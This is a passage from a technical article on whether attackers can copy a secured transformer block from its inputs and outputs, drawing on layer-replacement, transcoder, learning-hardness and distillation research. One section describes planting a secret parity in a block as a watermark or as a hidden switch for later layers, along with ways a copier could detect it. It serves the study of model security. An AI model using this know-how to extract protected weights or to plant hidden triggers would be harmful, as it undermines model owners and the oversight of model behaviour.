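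One step in the proof, that each layer exactly doubles the sum of the vectors over all positions, is also incorrect for ordinary attention. For example, if two positions hold the numbers 1 and 0, with attention weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the layer turns them into 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, and their sum is 2.4 instead of 2. The case for securing early layers therefore depends on the experiments.

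### Replacing several layers with one linear map

To make models smaller, researchers have replaced whole blocks with much simpler functions, fitted to the same kind of activations that an observer of a secured block can record. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) replaced several consecutive layers with one fitted linear map.

In Llama 3 8B, the researchers replaced eight of the 32 layers, which contain about 1.7 billion weights, with the map, which has 16.8 million. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell from 69.7% to 63.4%. Guessing would give about 37.5%, so the model kept 80% of its accuracy above chance. When they deleted the layers without replacing them, it kept 62%.

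Text prediction suffered more. Perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction and higher when prediction is worse, rose from 3.1 to 15.9 with the map, compared with 2,217 for deletion alone. Using 1,000 text samples instead of 8,000 gave almost the same accuracy, but a perplexity of 25.

Larger models tolerated more removal. Llama 3 70B kept 96.6% of its accuracy after losing a quarter of its weights and 90.6% after losing 37.5%, though these figures are not corrected for guessing. In a test that removed half of a model, accuracy fell to 38.6%, about what guessing would achieve. Further training can repair some of the damage. For Llama 2 7B with a quarter of its weights removed, training only the linear map on ordinary text reduced perplexity from 22.4 to 5.4, compared with 3.4 for the original model.

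Shopkhoev and colleagues chose the layers that changed the activations least, and their tests at different depths confirmed that these were the easiest to replace. A vendor who secured such layers would gain little protection, because an attacker wouldn't need to copy them. The results do not show that a linear map could replace the early layers that defeated the attacks of Huang and colleagues.

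### Fitting only the feed-forward layers

Transcoders provide evidence closer to the theory. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a transcoder as a network with one wide hidden layer that imitates a feed-forward layer. Researchers train it on the layer's inputs and outputs to study what the layer computes, using a penalty that keeps most of the transcoder's neurons inactive on any given input.

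Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked whether such students rediscover the original's hidden neurons. They used layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons. A transcoder with about 32,000 neurons matched 78% of them, and one with about 256,000 matched 93%. Widening it to a million did not increase the share further. A match means a cosine of at least 0.7 between the weight vectors (an angle of at most 46°). Matches can therefore be far from exact, but two random directions in the layer's 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Training from random weights thus approximately recovered most of the hidden neurons.

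The students copied some aspects of the original poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the derivatives of the transcoder and the original, which measure how the outputs change when the input changes slightly. The similarity between the derivatives was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match, and almost all of it came from the matched neurons.

Matched neurons accounted for almost none of the transcoder's activity in the first layers of Gemma 3 4B, but for more than half from the middle of the model onwards. Results for secured layers changed with depth in a similar way, but Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the transcoder result for early layers varies with the transcoder's initialisation and training.

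They also found that a closer fit to a layer can preserve the model's behaviour less well. They compared transcoders with a reduced version of the original layer, which kept only its most active neurons and added a trained linear correction. The reduced layer had the larger squared error but kept the whole model's predictions closer to the original. A distillation ratio is therefore an unreliable measure of how well an attacker has fitted the block itself.

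Transcoder training uses much more data than the attacks on secured layers did. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on 400 to 490 million word positions. Huang and colleagues used 51,000 prompts of at most 512 positions each, or no more than 26 million positions in total. An attacker with more data and training time might do better on early layers, although the scaling test gives little evidence of this.

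A layer's neurons are easier to find from its inputs and outputs together than from its outputs alone. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that its neurons' true output vectors are known. A transcoder, which is trained to predict the layer's outputs from its inputs, found vectors 52.6% closer to the true ones, by average cosine similarity, than those of a sparse autoencoder, a similar network trained only to reproduce the outputs.

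Transcoders also work outside language models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), transcoders that also received inputs from earlier layers typically explained 89% to 95% of the variance in the layers of two image-recognition models. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a harder test that replaced all 32 feed-forward layers of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders at once. The generated images kept the original composition and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

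## Why fitting often works although the worst case is hard

Transcoders recovered most of a trained layer's neurons by ordinary regression, although researchers believe that no fast algorithm can learn every network with one hidden layer from noisy labels. The usual explanation is that a hardness theorem guarantees only that some networks are hard to learn, and that the proofs build those networks from very special weights. On this account, training doesn't produce such weights, so regression succeeds on the networks people use. The theorems concern only some networks by definition, but the rest of the explanation needs evidence.

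### Special weights and random weights

The hard networks with one hidden layer do have fragile weights, and a small random change makes them easy for tensor methods to learn.

But Daniely and colleagues proved that some networks with two hidden layers and an output ReLU stay hard to learn even after their weights are perturbed, because their hidden code withstands the change. They left open what happens when the perturbation is so large that the weights are essentially random.

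Most networks with random weights can be learned, at least roughly. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) proves that a network with a fixed number of layers, no biases and independent Gaussian weights is usually close to a polynomial of low degree if its hidden layers are wide enough. A learner can fit that polynomial by linear regression on products of the inputs, or by training a ReLU network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. This agrees with the earlier figures for a wide random ReLU network, where the parts above degree two account for only about 3% of the variance, whereas a hidden code needs terms of high degree.

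The running time is polynomial in the network's size only if the allowed error is fixed. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and an error of 0.1, where a typical output has size 1, the paper's bound is the network's size raised to a power of about 3.9 million, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore explains why a rough copy of a random network is easy to get, but it gives no useful guarantee for an accurate copy.

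It also matters that the input distribution is fixed before the random weights are drawn. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi (2020) studied the reverse order, where an adversary sees the weights and then chooses the input distribution. They showed that most networks with one hidden layer are then hard to learn, assuming that no fast algorithm can prove that random logic puzzles have no solution.

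Linear algebra suggests why random weights don't prevent hard cases when the inputs can be tailored to them. If a network has no more hidden neurons than input coordinates, its random weight vectors are almost certainly linearly independent. Someone who knows the weights can then find an input that gives the neurons any chosen list of numbers, including the numbers that the neurons of a hard network would receive.

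A secured block falls between these two cases. Its inputs come from earlier layers that were trained together with it, so the input distribution does depend on the block's weights. Nothing in training favors adversarial inputs, but the theorem about random networks doesn't cover this case.

### What training is known to produce

The best direct measurement of whether trained networks resemble low-degree polynomials comes from small image classifiers. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives formulas for the polynomial that best approximates a network with one hidden layer when its inputs are Gaussian. For networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, quadratic polynomials explained well over 95% of the variance in the outputs. Small image changes designed to make the polynomial misclassify also made the original network misclassify, so the approximation captured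 some of how the network works.

The paper leaves the feed-forward layers of transformers to future work, so we can only assume that they are equally close to quadratic. If they are, fitting a rough copy would be feasible, because a quadratic function of 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million coefficients for each output, and the same examples can be used to fit all the outputs. But the later layers may depend on the few percent that the quadratic copy misses.

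More generally, gradient descent found a trained network's weights in a feasible amount of time, so the network is unlikely to compute anything that gradient descent cannot find. This is probably the best reason to expect copying to work, but the original training usually had advantages that the copier lacks. It used far more text than the attacks on secured layers did, and the block's gradients came from a complete model whose other layers were learning at the same time.

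The original training may also have included intermediate answers. Ren and colleagues point out that learning in stages is much easier when the learner sees the intermediate results, as in a curriculum or when a model learns from written-out reasoning. For example, a network can learn the parity of 20 given bits by first learning the parity of two of them, then of three, and so on, with a label at every stage. Someone trying to copy the network from its final outputs doesn't have the intermediate labels. So ordinary gradient descent can produce a network that another run of gradient descent can't copy from its inputs and outputs.

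### A planted parity

Suppose a company trains a block normally. The block has 4,096 outputs, and besides its usual inputs it receives 200 random bits, which it ignores. The company then secretly picks 20 of the bits and adds their parity, 0 or 1, to one of the outputs. If S is the number of ones among the secret bits, the parity is

ReLU(S) − 2·ReLU(S − 1) + 2·ReLU(S − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(S − 19),

so the change takes only 20 extra neurons. All the other neurons keep their trained weights, and a statistical test for typical weights would hardly notice the difference.

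There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose the secret bits. If the copier already knows the ordinary part of the output, each example rules out about half of the remaining choices, so roughly a hundred examples are enough in principle. But different parities are uncorrelated, so by the earlier counting argument, a method that uses only averages with a tolerance of 0.001 needs about 10²¹ queries.

A student that misses the parity altogether still succeeds by the usual measure, the share of variance explained. If each ordinary output has a variance of 1, the student can explain 99.99% of the total. Whether it is a good copy depends on what the parity is for. If the parity is a watermark, missing it may not matter to someone who wants a working model, but it would matter if the parity is a switch that changes how the later layers behave.

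A copier can also defeat the trick if the student fits the ordinary part well enough to tell a 0 from a 1. The copier can then subtract that part and read off the parity. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, with 200 unknowns that record which bits are in the secret set. Slightly more than 200 examples are usually enough to solve for them by Gaussian elimination. An observer who can choose the bits doesn't need the equations, because flipping one bit at a time shows which ones are in the set.

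Errors in the student's fit can block the first method, because if they sometimes turn a 0 into a 1, some of the equations are wrong and ordinary elimination fails. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that even with very little noise, the number of steps needed to learn the parity of k bits out of n is believed to be about n raised to a power proportional to k.

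### Parities of a few bits

When only a few bits are secret, ordinary training finds them. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including a simple transformer and networks with 10 to 1,000 ReLU neurons, on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With four bits out of 30, there are 27,405 possible sets of secret bits. For almost every combination of architecture, batch size, loss function and initialisation, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The transformer and the narrowest networks needed larger batches.

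In most of these runs, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. The evidence suggests that this fall came from gradual progress rather than a lucky guess after a long random search, although it looks like one. The weights moved gradually towards the secret bits while the error was still flat, and none of a million runs succeeded unusually early, as some random searches would.

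The gradient contains a weak signal from the start. Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity is their product, and take a ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1. The gradient for the weight on xᵢ is, up to sign, the average of

parity · xᵢ · (1 if the inputs add up to at least zero, otherwise 0).

Multiplying the parity by xᵢ cancels a bit if xᵢ is secret, leaving a product of k − 1 bits, and otherwise gives a product of k + 1 bits. The last factor is correlated more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the weights on secret bits get larger gradients. The difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it above the sampling error takes about n^(k−1) examples. For 200 bits, ignoring constants, that is 8 million examples for four secret bits and 320 billion for six.

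Training on parities is therefore slow, as the lower bounds predict, but it can succeed when k is small. Training time grew even faster with n in larger problems than in the smallest ones. A copier therefore learns little from a flat training curve, because the student might succeed after more steps or might need longer than anyone can wait.

### Flat regions without traps

Another common explanation for successful training is that the error surface has no bad local minima, so gradient descent can't get trapped. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, show that this isn't enough. They study tree tensor networks, which replace layers of neurons with small arrays of weights arranged in a tree. An array W that receives the vectors p and q from two branches below it computes

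output_c = sum over a and b of W_abc · p_a · q_b.

The arrays in such a network can act as logic gates. If (1, 0) stands for 0 and (0, 1) stands for 1, an array is a gate when W_abc is 1 for the correct output c given inputs a and b, and 0 otherwise. A tree of these gates can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including the parity of any subset of the inputs. As with neural networks, gradient descent with approximate average gradients can't learn all of these parities in polynomially many steps.

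Yet Furman and colleagues prove that for every target the network can represent, every local minimum with minimum norm has zero error. A setting of the weights has minimum norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. The minimum-norm condition is mild, because gradient descent with very small steps preserves minimum norm, and a penalty on large weights drives training towards it. Without the condition, a local minimum can have nonzero error, and Furman and colleagues construct an example. Even then, every setting with nonzero error has a path to lower error along which the error never rises.

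A very flat saddle point can slow the learner down. Suppose the learner is fitting a balanced tree to the parity of all n inputs, and every entry of every array is ½. The network then gives both answers equal weight on every input. To improve the fit, the learner has to change all n/2 arrays at the bottom of the tree and the one at the top. If a bottom array is left unchanged, the output doesn't depend on that array's two inputs, and a function that doesn't depend on every input is uncorrelated with the parity. The possible gain is therefore a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes. With 32 inputs and changes of size 0.1, the gain is around 10⁻¹⁷, ignoring constant factors.

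Gradients this small make descent extremely slow. Moving a distance s downhill from an ordinary saddle point lowers the error in proportion to s². If the error falls in proportion to s¹⁷ instead, with the same constant, gradient descent takes about three trillion times as long to get from s = 0.1 to s = 1.

The theorem about flatness concerns one saddle point in one family of networks. Furman and colleagues don't prove that training passes near it, and they note that noise in the gradients could change how long training takes to escape it. The example still refutes the claim that an error surface without bad minima guarantees fast learning.

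### Inputs with structure

The parities above are hard to learn partly because the input bits are independent, so knowing one bit doesn't help predict any other. Real data contain a lot of repetition. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) studies inputs whose d coordinates fall into a few clusters. Each cluster has a hidden bit, and every coordinate in the cluster is a noisy measurement of that bit. The label can be any function of the hidden bits, including their parity.

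In this model, extra coordinates make the hidden bits easier to detect. Suppose there are three clusters of 100 coordinates, and each coordinate differs from its cluster's hidden bit with probability 0.2. A majority vote within a cluster is wrong less than once in a billion times. The learner then has to learn a parity of three easily measured bits, whereas with 300 independent bits it would have to find the right three among 4,455,100 possible sets.

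Gradient descent can find the clusters without being given them. Cornacchia and Massoulié prove this for a simplified version that trains one layer at a time. If the number of clusters is fixed and the signal is strong in all of them, the number of examples needed grows only like a power of log d. In their simulations, a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons, trained in the standard way, learned the parity of three hidden bits. The number of examples it needed stayed nearly constant as d grew but increased with the noise.

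They also trained a network to recognise three types of blood cell from the activity of their genes. Groups of genes tend to rise and fall together, much as in the model. For any given number of training cells, using more than about 200 genes barely changed the accuracy. This fits the theory, although telling three well-separated cell types apart is much easier than computing a parity.

The few directions that dominate the activations of some language models could help a copier in the same way. However, the theorem requires a number of neurons exponential in the number of hidden bits, and nobody would expect a few bits to describe a piece of text. The block's output also may not depend on the directions with large variance.

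### When distillation is cheaper than learning

Distillation means replacing a trained model with a simpler one that imitates it, and people often say it takes fewer resources than learning from scratch. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) proves a version of this claim for models that output categories. Suppose that for every input distribution, models of the new type can imitate the original to any accuracy. Then about log(1/δ)/ε examples are enough for an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 461 examples, however large the original is.

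An outside observer can't use this result, because the distiller in the theorem has the original model, including its weights, and can compute its output on any input. The examples are unlabeled and only show which inputs occur in practice. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the distiller needs no examples, because the new class must contain the original function. An observer who gets 461 yes/no answers, however, learns at most 461 bits about the model.

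The theorem also doesn't account for computing time, and it can fail when the new type of model can't match the original. In the worst case, finding the best available imitation then takes a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs.

Access to a model's internals can also reduce the computation needed. Boix-Adserà trained networks to compute random decision trees on 100 input bits, then recovered the trees by testing which simple logical conditions were linear functions of the networks' internal activations. For trees of depth four, the method recovered all five trees with about 93,500 tests, 0.15% of the number an exhaustive search would need. A secured block hides these activations, but an owner who makes the block smaller exposes more of them.

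### What partial knowledge can replace

Most attackers know something about the target besides its outputs. Knowing the architecture doesn't remove the worst-case obstacles, because the hardness theorems assume that the learner knows it. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, for example, the learner can know the number of neurons and the nonlinearity, and only the weights are secret.

An architecture that matches the structure of the task can still greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The designers of Ren and colleagues' deep network, for instance, need to know how many symbols each rule produces so that they can group the inputs accordingly. The network succeeds without identifying the original rules, which the labels generally don't determine.

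A related public model could help more. Suppose the company started from public weights and fine-tuned the gated feed-forward block described earlier by adding a rank-16 correction to each of its three matrices, a common way to save memory. The corrections have at most 724,992 unknown numbers, compared with 135 million weights in the whole block. By the same counting of equations, 177 examples could be enough instead of 33,024.

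The public weights would also give the copier a good starting point. In the single-neuron problems, a student that starts close to the target skips the slow initial search. The same would plausibly happen with a transformer layer, but the evidence is indirect. In the attacks of Huang and colleagues, the replacement blocks started from random weights, so their failures on early layers don't show how well an attacker would do with the weights of a closely related public model. Public weights wouldn't help with a parity that the company planted afterwards, because they contain no information about which bits the parity uses.
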